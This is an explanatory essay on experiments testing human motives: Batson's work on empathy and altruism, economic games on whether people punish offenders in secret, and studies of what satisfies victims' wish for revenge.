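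A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the controls matter. Suppose that of 200 people who punish thieves, 100 want thieves to suffer for its own sake. For the other 100, punishment is a proxy for something else, such as safety. Before any test, the probability that a given punisher has the terminal motive is 0.5.

The experimenter removes the deterrent effect. Of the 100 people with the terminal motive, 90 keep punishing and 10 decide it isn't worth the money. Of the 100 for whom punishment is a proxy, 40 also keep punishing: 15 doubt that the payoff has gone, 12 get some other benefit, 8 act from habit and 5 follow a general rule. That makes 130 people who persist, 90 of them with the terminal motive. In terms of probabilities:

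probability of a terminal motive, given persistence = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

So persistence raises the probability of a terminal motive from 0.5 to about 0.69. If the experimenter adds controls for all four explanations and only 10 of the proxy group keep punishing, then 90 of the 100 people who persist have the terminal motive, and the probability rises to 0.9.

The controls make less difference to what we can infer when the motive fades. Without them, 10 people with the terminal motive and 60 from the proxy group stop punishing, so someone who stops has about a 0.14 chance of having the terminal motive. With them, the chance is 0.10.

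If the results of an uncontrolled test were independent within each group, persisting twice would raise the probability to about 0.84. But someone who punished from habit the first time will probably do so again, so repeating the test adds little, and adding different controls is more useful.

Controls can also make the test less informative. Suppose the experimenter stresses so heavily that the fine is useless that people feel foolish paying for it, and only 50 of those with the terminal motive persist, along with 10 of the proxy group. Persistence would still be good evidence of the terminal motive, at about 0.83. But someone who stopped would now have about a 0.36 chance of having that motive, so stopping would be much weaker evidence against it.

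### Why do people help?

Psychologists have used the payoff-removal test longest to study why people help. People help someone in need more often when they feel empathy for that person, which Batson defines as feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's need. An egoist can reply that empathic people help to end their own distress at the sight of suffering, to avoid blame or guilt, or to earn praise and feel good about themselves. By 1991, Batson and Shaw could cite more than twenty experiments that tested one or more of these replies.

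The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks while she worked at a task. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was an actor. After two rounds, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student who was watching whether they would take her place.

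The researchers varied how easily the student could avoid watching Elaine's pain. They told some students that they would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused, and told others that they could leave. People tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the researchers also showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very like the student's own or very different.

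If empathic students wanted only to end their own distress, leaving would do that as well as helping, and at no cost. If they wanted Elaine's pain to stop, leaving would achieve nothing. The two explanations therefore differ only about empathic students who could easily leave:

| Student | If empathic people help to end their own distress | If empathic people help for Elaine's sake |
|---|---|---|
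| Little empathy, hard to leave | Helps often | Helps often |
| Little empathy, easy to leave | Helps less | Helps less |
| Strong empathy, hard to leave | Helps often | Helps often |
| Strong empathy, easy to leave | Helps less | Helps often |

The results matched the right-hand column. Helping was relatively rare only among students who felt little empathy and could easily leave. Permission to leave made the students who felt little empathy less willing to help, so they believed it and cared about it. The empathic students' persistence therefore can't be explained by nobody taking the permission seriously. Batson and colleagues found the same pattern with another person in need and another way of making escape easy.

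But the check doesn't rule out that the empathic students expected to keep thinking about Elaine after leaving the room. In the encyclopedia's example, people might still worry about their own mother after leaving her in grave distress. If empathic students expected to go on feeling bad, helping was still their best way to feel better, and the experimenters hadn't removed the payoff. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the person in need out of their minds. Empathy was associated with helping even when people expected to forget easily. According to the encyclopedia, this is evidence that the expectation of lingering distress plays no significant role in experiments like Batson's.

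In one experiment, the motive to help did fade. Batson and colleagues told participants that the shocks they would take were the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even people with a good deal of empathy then behaved as egoism predicts. The researchers thought the wish to avoid pain had outweighed the wish to help. They had deliberately described the shocks as painful, expecting this result, which matters because an explanation invented afterwards could excuse any failure. The result still shows that the altruistic motive, if there was one, had a limit.

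### Removing one payoff after another

Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues next examined the fear of disapproval. In an experiment published in 1986, they gave participants notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They asked some participants to read the notes objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. Then they offered everyone the chance to spend time with her.

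For some participants, the experimenters made sure that nobody would know about a refusal. The notes and replies travelled in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had considered meeting her. Other participants understood that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Empathic participants offered Janet more time than less empathic ones whether or not anyone would find out. If empathic people help only to avoid looking heartless, secrecy should have removed this difference.

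Guilt is harder to remove than an audience, though, because people can feel guilty even when no one else knows they didn't help. Batson and Shaw describe three experiments in which researchers instead gave people a good excuse for not helping. In one, participants saw a pledge form on which either five or two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. Participants with little empathy were less likely to help when only two had agreed, but those with strong empathy helped as readily as when five had.

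In another experiment, participants could work on a task that earned them raffle tickets for a $30 prize, on a task that spared someone else electric shocks, or on both. In one version, participants were told that one task used numbers and the other used letters, and that most people preferred whichever kind went with the raffle, which gave them a respectable reason to choose it. Strongly empathic people kept working to prevent the shocks.

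The last of the three also measured effort. Participants who volunteered to take another person's shocks first had to pass a test, and some heard that most students failed it. Anyone in that group who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then do badly without being blamed. People with little empathy did worse on the test when they thought it was hard than when they thought it was easy, while people with strong empathy did better. A wish to avoid guilt does not easily explain that extra effort.

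Batson and colleagues also looked at what satisfied the motive, which can be more informative than whether it persisted. Participants expected to save someone from shocks without any sacrifice. Some then learned that they wouldn't get the chance, and some learned that the shocks had been cancelled. Empathic participants' mood improved whenever the threat to the other person ended, whether or not they had ended it. If they had wanted the credit for helping, losing the chance should have disappointed them. Similarly, someone who wants a thief to suffer might be content if the thief lost his money by accident, but someone who wants to punish him personally would not.

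This result doesn't rule out every egoistic explanation. Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed in 1989 that empathic people help for the pleasure of sharing in another person's relief. Batson and Shaw accept that none of the evidence described above counts against this, because such a helper would also be glad if chance ended the suffering. Researchers can test the explanation by telling people that they will never learn how the other person got on, which removes the pleasure. Batson and colleagues tried to rule out shared joy in a 1991 study. In 1989 they had rejected another egoistic explanation, that empathic people help to relieve their own sadness, after testing it.

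### Several motives at once

By the late 1990s some of Batson's critics accepted that he had good evidence of real selflessness. But *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), by Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, objected that he had removed the payoffs one at a time, ruling out concern for social approval in one situation, guilt in another and sadness in a third. Different selfish motives may operate in different situations, so guilt, for example, might have produced the helping in the experiment that ruled out approval.

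Cialdini and colleagues instead measured several motives in the same people, including one that Batson had not. They called it oneness, a sense that one's own identity overlaps with another person's. If people see part of themselves in those they feel close to, helping them may not be selfless. Participants rated oneness by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and by saying how readily they would use the word "we" about themselves and the other person.

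In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. They said how much they would do to help, from nothing to offering a home without rent. Willingness to help had a correlation of 0.45 with empathic concern and 0.76 with oneness. In a statistical model that included both, along with distress and sadness, empathic concern no longer significantly predicted helping. Oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in helping beyond what the other measures explained, and empathic concern for less than half of one per cent. The results were similar when the person had died and left two orphaned children, and when the person only needed to make a phone call.

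These studies measure several motives at once, which Batson's did not, but they are weaker evidence in other ways. The students only said what they would do in imagined situations, and nobody had to take a shock or give up an afternoon. The oneness questions may also have measured closeness instead, since the instructions asked participants to pick the circles that best described their relationship. In that case the studies would show that people do more for those they are close to, whatever their motive.

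Batson had already doubted that people lose track of the difference between themselves and others, except perhaps in mystical states. In 1997 he and his colleagues replied to Cialdini's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out several problems with its methods and ran two experiments that avoided them, in which empathy again clearly contributed to helping.

The encyclopedia's own objection is philosophical. Someone who saves money at 30 for her old age is acting for herself, because the old woman will be the same person. For helping a friend to be selfish in that sense, the helper would have to believe that she and her friend are one person, and choosing overlapping circles or saying "we" doesn't show that anyone believes this. Cialdini and colleagues themselves say that the merging is conceptual and that people don't confuse their bodies or situations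 with someone else's. They also argue that a feeling of oneness may be a sign of shared genes, so that helping a relative serves one's own genes. That argument is about the function of helping and doesn't settle what motivates the helper.

Some desires involve both oneself and another person, which makes them less obvious to classify. The philosopher Joshua May (2011) gives two examples in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*. Milhouse wants to kiss Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it. Nate sees a woman trapped under a car and wants to be the one who helps her. Milhouse's desire is satisfied only if he benefits, while Nate's requires that the woman benefit. May proposes classifying such desires by whose benefit they require. One way to find out is to ask whether someone would still have the desire if they believed that a particular person would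 not benefit, which is a payoff-removal test done as a thought experiment. He uses this distinction to argue that one of the strongest supposedly selfish explanations of Batson's results is not selfish.

### What the experiments leave open

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, could account for the evidence, and that the empathy-altruism hypothesis therefore had to stand until someone proposed a better one. He borrowed Sherlock Holmes's principle that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth, which works only if every possible explanation has been considered.

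The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism, revised in March 2025, disputes that the list of egoistic motives is complete. One possible egoistic motive is fear of divine punishment. Many people believe that God sees what they do and wants them to help. Sealed envelopes can't hide a refusal from God, so Fultz and colleagues' experiment didn't remove that payoff for believers. Neither did the experiments in which participants could leave.

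The entry treats explanations that are neither selfish nor altruistic as a larger gap. A person may help because she has an ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle or to follow a social norm she learned from her culture. She may also help without any ultimate desire, because she was rewarded for helping in the past or because evolution built in a tendency to help. Batson designed none of his experiments to rule out these possibilities. The entry concludes that "there is still much work to be done", though it credits Batson with more progress in four decades than philosophers had made by argument in two thousand years.

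Most of the experiments also used few participants, and many psychological findings have failed to replicate. A preregistered 2018 study of 680 people did confirm the link between empathy and helping, but both sides already accepted that link and disagreed about the motive behind it.

Batson never tested the rival explanations that matter most for retribution. If someone pays to make a thief suffer, and every selfish motive has been ruled out, three explanations remain: she thinks he deserves it, she is upholding a rule against theft, or she is acting from habit. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that upholding justice is ever an ultimate goal, and of none that rules it out.

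## Do people still punish when punishment can deter no one?

A secret fine can't deter anyone, so one way to run the payoff-removal test on deterrence is to let people punish in secret and see whether they still pay to do it.

A fine is hard to keep secret because players can usually work out from their earnings that somebody fined them. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, point out that in most earlier games everyone knew all the payoffs, so anyone who lost money could see why. Even if players never meet again, as Crockett and colleagues note, a player who hears that someone fined him for cheating may cheat less outside the laboratory, and the punisher may be hoping for that.

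### Hiding the fine

Crockett and colleagues built a game in which unknown amounts could hide a fine from the player who was fined. A punisher and a bystander each started with 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied each stake by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee then chose whether to send back nothing, a quarter or half of the money that had come from one of the two, and a computer chose what he sent back to the other. Sending back nothing was a breach of trust, because people who entrust money to someone expect a return. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it on fining the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 the punisher spent.

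The punisher was the victim of any unfairness when the trustee chose what to return to the punisher, and only an onlooker when the trustee chose what to return to the bystander. Earlier experiments had compared victims in two-player games with onlookers in three-player games, so any difference might have come from the extra person watching.

In the open games, the trustee's payment came with a letter telling him whether the punisher had fined him and by how much. In the hidden games, he received only the money. He didn't know how much the two stakes had grown to or what the computer had sent back, so he couldn't work out whether the punisher had fined him. For example, a trustee who returned nothing might receive 20 francs. The multiplier may have been 2, so that two stakes of 5 francs became 20 and nobody fined him. Or it may have been 3, so that the stakes became 30 and the punisher spent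 his whole 5 francs to take 10 away.

In a third set of games, the computer chose both returns, so the trustee had done nothing wrong, though he might still end up much richer than the punisher. A punisher moved by envy or spite should fine this trustee as readily as a trustee who chose to be mean, while a punisher who cares about wrongdoing should not.

The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23. Each played 54 games, with different people every time. The experimenters had collected the other players' choices in advance, so they could show every punisher the same games without deceiving anybody. They paid each punisher for one game chosen at random, so any fine might cost him real money. Before starting, each punisher had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden fines.

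### What the punishers paid for

The men fined trustees more often and more heavily for returning nothing than for returning a quarter or a half. They did this even in the hidden games, where the trustee would never know about the fine. Someone who cared only about deterrence would have had no reason to treat fair and unfair trustees differently in those games.

The table gives the size of these differences as Cohen's *d*, which psychologists conventionally call small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. The last row shows how much more strongly punishers reacted to an unfair return when the trustee chose it than when the computer did.

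| What the punishers distinguished | Victim: whether to fine | Victim: amount spent | Onlooker: whether to fine | Onlooker: amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair from fair returns, open fines | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Unfair from fair returns, hidden fines | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Chosen from computer-made unfairness, hidden fines | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Envy and spite explain only some of the hidden fines. Victims spent more to fine trustees who had chosen the return themselves than trustees whose return a computer had chosen, even though the returns were equal. Onlookers made the same distinction only when the bystander got nothing back.

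The evidence is weakest for how much onlookers spent on hidden fines. The difference in their spending between fair and unfair trustees fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). The difference in whether they fined at all was clearer (*p* = 0.017). Victims spent more than onlookers on hidden fines when the trustee had chosen the unfair outcome (*d* = 0.52), but the two roles did not reliably differ when the computer had chosen it.

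Onlookers provide a better test than victims of whether people care that wrongdoers get what they deserve. A victim who secretly fines the trustee who cheated him may just want revenge. The trustee did not wrong the onlooker, so an onlooker who pays to fine him has less of a personal grudge to satisfy. The evidence for secret punishment is therefore stronger for victims, whose punishment more closely resembles revenge, than for onlookers, whose punishment more closely resembles what philosophers call retribution.

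Both victims (*d* = 0.68) and onlookers (*d* = 0.66) spent even more on punishment when the trustee would find out about it. Crockett and colleagues attribute the extra spending to the value of telling someone that they broke a norm, though the punishers may also have wanted the trustee to feel bad on reading the letter. These effect sizes don't show what share of the punishment was retributive, because they come from the test statistics and reflect how reliably the men distinguished between trustees, not how many francs they spent.

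Perhaps some of the men didn't believe that the fines were secret. The quiz shows only that they understood the instructions. But they spent less on hidden fines than on open ones, so most of them probably took the secrecy seriously. Even if a trustee found out and reformed, the punisher couldn't have saved money in later games, because he played each game with a new trustee. Only strangers would benefit, so doubt could explain the hidden fines only if the punishers were willing to pay for those strangers' sake. The experimenters could have tested whether doubt mattered by varying the chance that a trustee would find out, but they compared only open and hidden fines.

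The design does less to rule out a learned habit of retaliating. In ordinary life people get angry at those who meant to cheat them, not at those who were merely lucky, so such a habit would also distinguish the trustee's choices from the computer's. The men couldn't unlearn the habit during the session, because the experimenters had already collected the trustees' choices and no punisher could see that a fine had failed to change anything.

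### Children and piggy banks

Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, adapted this game for 238 German pupils aged 9 to 12. Each pupil played an onlooker and imagined that another child, the distributor, had ten piggy banks and shared them with a third child, the receiver. The onlooker then opened the banks in private. The distributor always had 24 coins, the receiver 6 and the onlooker 10. For each coin the onlooker gave up, the distributor lost two. Because the distributor didn't know how many coins each bank had held, a distributor who ended up with only a few couldn't tell a fine from bad luck.

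Every child played four rounds, which differed in how the distributor had behaved and in who would hear about the fine:

| Condition | What the distributor did | Who would learn of the fine | Average coins spent, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Shared the banks equally, but had better luck | Nobody | 4.55 |
| Hidden | Gave away two banks of ten | Nobody | 5.10 |
| Private | Gave away two banks of ten | The distributor | 6.18 |
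| Public | Gave away two banks of ten | A bystander, but not the distributor | 6.38 |

The public condition is a useful addition to the Zurich design because the offender never learns of the fine. A punisher might choose an open fine to make the offender feel bad, but that motive can't explain any extra spending in the public condition. That spending must be aimed at the bystander, most obviously to discourage him from doing the same.

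All three planned comparisons showed reliable differences. The children spent 0.55 coins more on an unfair distributor than on a lucky one when nobody would know (*p* = 0.003, *d* = 0.19). Compared with this hidden condition, they spent 1.08 coins more if the distributor would find out (*d* = 0.37) and 1.28 more if the bystander would (*d* = 0.40).

These averages let us roughly divide the punishment by motive. Of the 6.18 coins that children spent in the private condition, they would have spent 4.55, or 74 per cent, to punish a distributor who was merely lucky. Retribution accounts for 9 per cent and teaching the distributor a lesson for 17 per cent. In the public condition, the shares are 71 per cent for luck, 9 per cent for retribution and 20 per cent for the lesson to the bystander. Excluding the share for luck, retribution accounts for about a third of the spending.

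The division assumes that motives add up and that spending on the lucky distributor reflects a dislike of inequality. The second assumption is doubtful because the coins were imaginary, and the children knew it. They gave up nearly half of them to fine someone who had shared equally. This may show a strong taste for equality, but the ten-year-olds may also have spent coins because the game gave them nothing more interesting to do.

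The order of the rounds is a bigger problem. Every child played the control round first, then the hidden, private and public rounds, and average spending rose each time. Children may have grown angrier as they met one unfair distributor after another. Or they may have guessed that each new rule was supposed to change their answer, especially since the experimenters told them outright that a hidden fine couldn't teach the distributor a lesson. Twardawski and Hilbig acknowledge that one round may have affected the next. They fixed the order to keep the instructions simple and left out comprehension questions so that the session wouldn't feel like a school test. The children did rate the tasks as easy (4.38 out of 5 on average).

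The two teams calculated *d* differently, so the children's retributive effect of *d* = 0.19 can't be compared directly with the Zurich results. Recalculated with the formula that reproduces those results, it is about 0.39, not far below the 0.47 for the amount that adult onlookers spent on hidden fines. The two experiments therefore roughly agree on how consistently people punish in secret when they have no stake of their own.

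Younger children also seem to punish when doing so can deter no one. *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives* (2021) reports two preregistered studies in which 251 children aged about five to seven could punish a wrongdoer by making a sacrifice themselves. They did so when punishment could only harm the wrongdoer, and considerably more when it would also teach the wrongdoer a lesson. Twardawski and Hilbig had chosen older children partly because earlier research hadn't found retributive thinking before the age of eight.

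### When punishment is free, and when it is not

Molnar and colleagues tested secret punishment on American adults recruited online. They paired people to share the dull task of moving 50 on-screen sliders to set positions. Both would earn $1.50, and one of them decided how to divide the work. The researchers let this person choose only between doing five sliders and doing ten, but didn't tell the partner that there had been no fairer option. The partner, left with at least 40 sliders, then learned that each of them would get a surprise bonus of a dollar. The partner could cut the other person's bonus by 50 or 90 cents at no cost, or leave it alone.

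In one group, the person who had divided the work would never learn that the bonus could have been larger. Of the 199 partners in this group, 43 per cent took away 90 cents and another 20 per cent took away 50 cents. The offenders didn't know that anyone could punish them, which makes the secrecy hard to doubt. The researchers also asked participants whether they thought their partner was a computer program, and the main comparisons held whether or not those who suspected this were included.

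But this group's choices don't show that people want to punish wrongdoers for what they did. Taking the money cost the partners nothing, and the researchers had no comparison group in which chance had divided the work. Many partners may have thought it unfair for someone to receive the same bonus after doing a fifth of the work or less. Molnar and colleagues interpret the secret cuts as a wish for a fair division of money. They reserve "retribution" for wanting the offender to suffer, and someone who doesn't know he lost money doesn't suffer from losing it.

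Crockett and colleagues call the same behaviour retributive, because the punisher makes a wrongdoer worse off. In their computer games, players imposed smaller fines for the same unequal split when nobody had chosen it, which gives this reading some support. Someone who cared only about the final split would have imposed equal fines in both cases. However, someone who thinks that cheats are entitled to a smaller share would also fine them more, and that view is hard to separate from a belief that people should get what they deserve.

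Cost strongly affects whether people punish. Claessens and colleagues had representative British and American samples play six stealing games, and 43 per cent of the players never paid to punish anyone. Of these, 72 per cent said that they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. The researchers never varied what the thief would learn, so the games didn't test the effect of secrecy. But each game was played only once, so punishing couldn't protect a player from later thefts.

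Only 11 people, about 0.5 per cent, followed the revenge pattern exactly, paying to punish whenever they lost money to theft. Another 24, or 1.2 per cent, punished every deliberate theft, including one from a stranger, and nothing else. That pattern fits norm enforcement and desert equally well. A further 265 people, or 13 per cent, punished only where doing so reduced a gap in earnings, either between themselves and the thief or among all the players.

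These counts probably understate how many people care about revenge or desert. A participant matched a pattern only by making all twelve decisions as predicted, and 41 per cent matched none. In one game, spending 10 pence took only 10 pence from the thief, compared with 30 in the other games. Someone who wanted thieves to suffer might reasonably decline to punish in that game, and would then not be counted. Claessens and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for occasional slips, and never punishing was still the most common strategy, followed by equalising everyone's earnings.

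The Zurich results are compatible with this, because an average can rise when only a few men in a group pay for secret fines. The children's results also fit, since most of their spending didn't depend on whether the distributor had been unfair. People who punish in secret often seem to be levelling earnings, and a smaller part of their punishment depends on what the offender did.

In the British and American samples, 38 per cent of participants doubted that their decisions had real consequences for others. Such doubt would probably make a terminal wish for retribution harder to detect, because people have no reason to punish a thief they think is imaginary.

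### A rule for a world where offenders find out

Most people learn to punish where the offender notices, so they may keep punishing when he can't. In one version of this explanation from economics, players mistake a one-time meeting for one of a series and punish to protect their future earnings. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) reasoned that players should make this mistake less often as it becomes more obvious that punishment can't benefit them. If the explanation is right, they should then punish less.

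In one experiment, 132 people from universities around Boston played in groups of four whose members changed every round. Each player received 20 tokens and could put some into a common project. Each token put in returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group gained but the contributor lost. Players could then pay one token to take three from another member. In two sessions, with 44 people, players learned after each round how much the others had fined them. In the other four, with 88 people, they learned this only after ten rounds.

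Delaying the news did not reduce punishment. Across all rounds, the share of players who punished was about 12 percentage points higher when the news came late, and players spent slightly more on punishment. (One summary sentence in the paper has the direction reversed, but the averages and the regressions both show an increase.) The increase may reflect chance differences between the groups, because contributions in the two kinds of session already differed in the first round, before anyone had fined anyone.

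However, punishers in Zurich spent less when their fines were hidden. One possible reason for the difference is that the punishers in Boston knew the players would eventually find out. Learning about a fine could still change someone's behaviour later, and in most sessions everyone went on to play another ten rounds.

The Boston result counts against the idea that people punish because they miscalculate their chances of meeting again, but not against a rule that ignores those chances, such as "fine anyone who takes a free ride", which predicts no drop in punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak concede that the two theories predict the same behaviour if people's preferences and mistakes can change freely with the setting. The drop in Zurich shows that many people don't follow a rule that ignores circumstances completely, though they may follow one that adjusts punishment to circumstances without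 stopping it. Neither experiment asked people to choose a rule for secret fines alone.

*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* tested whether giving punishers more reason to think about consequences changes how much they punish. Groups of four played a similar game once, for real money. The researchers told only some players that they would later learn how much the others regretted their contributions and what the others would contribute next time. Among the 203 players who understood the game, expecting this information made no detectable difference to how much they spent on punishment.

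This is only weak evidence that punishers don't care about reforming free riders. The news wouldn't have made a fine more effective, and someone who wants to deter another person doesn't need to hear that it worked. Targets in both groups could also see their fines, so a wish to deter could have motivated punishers equally in each.

If people learn to punish for strategic reasons and then continue out of habit when it no longer serves those purposes, children should show strategic motives first. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* reviews developmental research and argues that young children give up resources to punish wrongdoers even when they stand to gain nothing, and that concerns such as reputation and self-protection appear only later.

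That order makes it less likely that people come to value punishment by discovering for themselves that it benefits them. But a child can learn a rule without having a strategy. By the age of five she has seen many adults punish misbehaviour, nearly always where the offender could see it, and she may have copied them without asking what the punishment was for.

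## What exactly do punishers want?

Some people pay to fine a cheat who will never find out, so they must want something other than to deter him. But they may be wrong about what it is. A victim might say that she wants the thief to suffer, when what she wants for its own sake is for him to admit that he wronged her. She may think of suffering because people seldom admit such things until they have suffered for them. She would still have a terminal motive, but it would be to get the admission.

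### Four things a victim might be after

Suppose a court fines a thief. He suffers, he learns why, the verdict restores the victim's standing as someone whom others may not rob, and she feels better. She may want any one of these for its own sake and the rest only as means or by-products. They usually come together, so she has little reason to ask herself which one matters to her. An experimenter could find out by supplying one and withholding the others:

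| What she wants for its own sake | She would be content if | She would not be content if |
|---|---|---|
| The thief suffers | He broke his leg and never connected it with the theft | He saw that he had wronged her, and it didn't trouble him |
| The thief understands why he deserves punishment | He saw that he deserved a fine, though nobody ever collected it | He paid the fine and put it down to bad luck |
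| She regains her standing | People stopped treating her as easy to rob, though the thief neither suffered nor repented | The thief suffered and repented, but people still treated her as easy to rob |
| She feels better | She took a pill that calmed her | The thief paid and apologised, and she felt as bad as before |

Or she may want the thief both to suffer and to know that the theft is the reason. In that case, neither his suffering nor his understanding would be enough alone.

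According to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, the social psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues have compared two hypotheses about what victims want. The comparative suffering hypothesis is that victims want the offender to suffer as they did. If it is true, the victim needn't cause the suffering. For example, someone would be satisfied if a colleague who had schemed against him ripped his trousers during a presentation. The understanding hypothesis is that victims want the offender to grasp why they took revenge. Adam Smith, quoted in Jarrett's (2011) *What makes revenge sweet?*, held a similar view. He thought that the main aim of revenge is often to bring the offender back to "a more just sense of what he owes us". This aim also involves the victim's standing, because an offender who sees what he owes her no longer thinks he may treat her as he likes.

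### Punishing someone who will never know

If punishers want the offender to understand, then fines he knows about are poor evidence that people are retributivists. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, argued that all the earlier evidence had this weakness. Economists had found that people pay to punish cheats, and psychologists had found that people think it right to punish wrongdoers. But participants in all these studies expected the offender to know about the punishment, so they may have been punishing to express disapproval or to tell him that he had broken a norm. Communication is a confound here because the studies did not separate it from retribution.

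Nadelhoffer and colleagues used economic games to test whether people still punish when the punished person cannot learn of it. In the first study, 74 Americans imagined that another player could destroy up to $2 belonging to a third. Each participant then decided what bonus the destructive player would receive. The participant could let them both have $4, give up $1 to cost the other player $3, or give up $2 to cost him all $4. Some participants read that he would know about any deduction. Others read that he had never heard of the bonus and would never learn that he had lost any of it. The two groups did not differ in how they punished.

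A preference for equality could explain some of this punishment, because a player who had destroyed $2 and then received $4 was much better off than his victim. The payoffs in Nadelhoffer and colleagues' later studies, with 41 and 180 people, made that explanation unlikely. In the last study, the victim started with 20 tokens and could lose at most 10, while the offender and the punisher were each due 10. The offender never had more than anyone else, so fining him only made the outcome less equal. Participants played for real money, at 12 cents a token, and had to answer questions about the rules correctly. Again, people were no less likely to punish an offender who would never know about the punishment.

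These samples are too small to show that the message makes no difference. The last study divided its 180 people among five roles and conditions, so if the groups were equal, about 36 punishers expected the offender to know and about 36 did not. If about half of each group punished, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Crockett and colleagues had each participant make many more decisions, and found that people spent more on open fines. Sending a message probably adds to people's reasons for punishing, but some people punish even when they can't send one.

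A hidden fine sends the offender no message, causes them no distress, and can't restore the victim's standing in anyone else's eyes. The secret punishers only made someone who had done harm end up with less. A wish that wrongdoers "suffer" can mean wanting them to be worse off or wanting them to feel bad, and secret punishment is evidence only for wanting them to be worse off.

### Does the offender have to understand?

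People who would punish in secret may still prefer the offender to know why they were punished. Molnar and colleagues asked 194 people to imagine that a partner had left them with 85 per cent of a shared task for the same pay. Participants could cut the partner's surprise bonus of a dollar by any amount, at no cost, and send one of four messages or none. Of the 169 who cut the bonus, 47 per cent chose to tell the partner that they had done so because of the unfair split. Another 16 per cent chose to give the unfairness as the reason without saying who had made the cut.

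These choices could still reflect a wish to make the partner suffer, because either message would also tell him what he had lost. But 23 per cent of those who took the whole dollar sent no message. One of them wanted the partner to have less money without feeling worse, explaining that the partner didn't deserve a bonus but that they weren't "trying to be malicious".

Molnar and colleagues then had 1,959 people make such choices for real money. Some had to choose between a harsher punishment and a better-explained one. People who would otherwise have punished harshly accepted a milder punishment if it let them tell the offender the reason for it. The researchers found very little evidence that people want merely to inflict suffering.

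Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, studied what satisfies victims after an offence. In their experiment, the offender suffered through either the participant's revenge or bad luck, and either did or did not signal that he understood why. Participants then did a lexical decision task, judging whether strings of letters were words, which measured how readily aggressive words came to mind compared with other words. Earlier research, described by Denzler et al. (2008) in *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression*, had found that words connected with something a person intends to do come to mind more easily until they have done it, and less easily afterwards. If aggressive words come to mind less easily, the wish to retaliate has probably been met.

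Participants' aggressive thoughts subsided when they had taken revenge and the offender showed that he understood why. In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, an account by the researchers themselves, adds that revenge without this understanding did not have that effect. Participants can't easily tailor their answers on this measure to make themselves look good, but it is indirect, since a person might stop thinking about aggression because the offender's reply surprised or calmed them. In later studies, Gollwitzer and colleagues tricked students into thinking that a fellow student had treated them unfairly, and the avengers were most satisfied when the offender expressed understanding.

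In three studies, Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (*Get the Message*, 2014) varied what victims heard from the offender after punishing him. Victims were most satisfied when he both acknowledged that they had meant to punish him and showed that his attitude to wrongdoing had changed for the better. Funk and colleagues concluded that punishment is neither satisfying nor dissatisfying in itself. Bauer and Poama (*Does suffering suffice?*, 2020) cite a laboratory experiment by Funk in which punishers who thought the offender had suffered more were not, overall, more satisfied that justice had been done.

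But other experiments have found that suffering matters. Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *A Painful Message*, gave 514 American adults summaries of criminal cases that varied in whether the offender had suffered from his punishment and whether he understood that his crime was wrong. Participants were more satisfied with the sentence, and less inclined to punish further, if he had suffered or understood. Both together did not satisfy people more than either alone, though the researchers had predicted they would. The pattern was the same for theft and aggravated robbery, and for participants who imagined themselves as the victim or as a third party.

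If suffering and understanding were separate ends, having both should be better than having one. Perhaps either was enough to satisfy these participants fully. Or perhaps they took each as a sign of the other, since a criminal whose punishment hurts has probably thought about why he is in prison. The participants had little information beyond a short case summary, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

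The best evidence that victims want offenders to suffer comes from studies of what makes victims stop punishing. In *What stops revenge taking?*, Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer compared how severely participants punished an opponent before and after seeing his reaction. Visible pain reduced later punishment most, while sad faces and verbal reports of suffering had no effect. In *Facing Enemies*, Mitschke measured participants' facial muscles and found signs of pleasure at a provoker's pain, followed by milder punishment. The provoker's sadness produced neither effect.

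Neither hypothesis predicts all of this. Someone who wanted the offender to suffer should accept sadness or a report of suffering as well as pain, and a grimace of pain doesn't show that he understands anything. Pain may matter because it shows that the punishment worked, while sadness could have any cause. If so, participants wanted their own retaliation to hurt, which is closer to revenge than to a wish that wrongdoers suffer in general.

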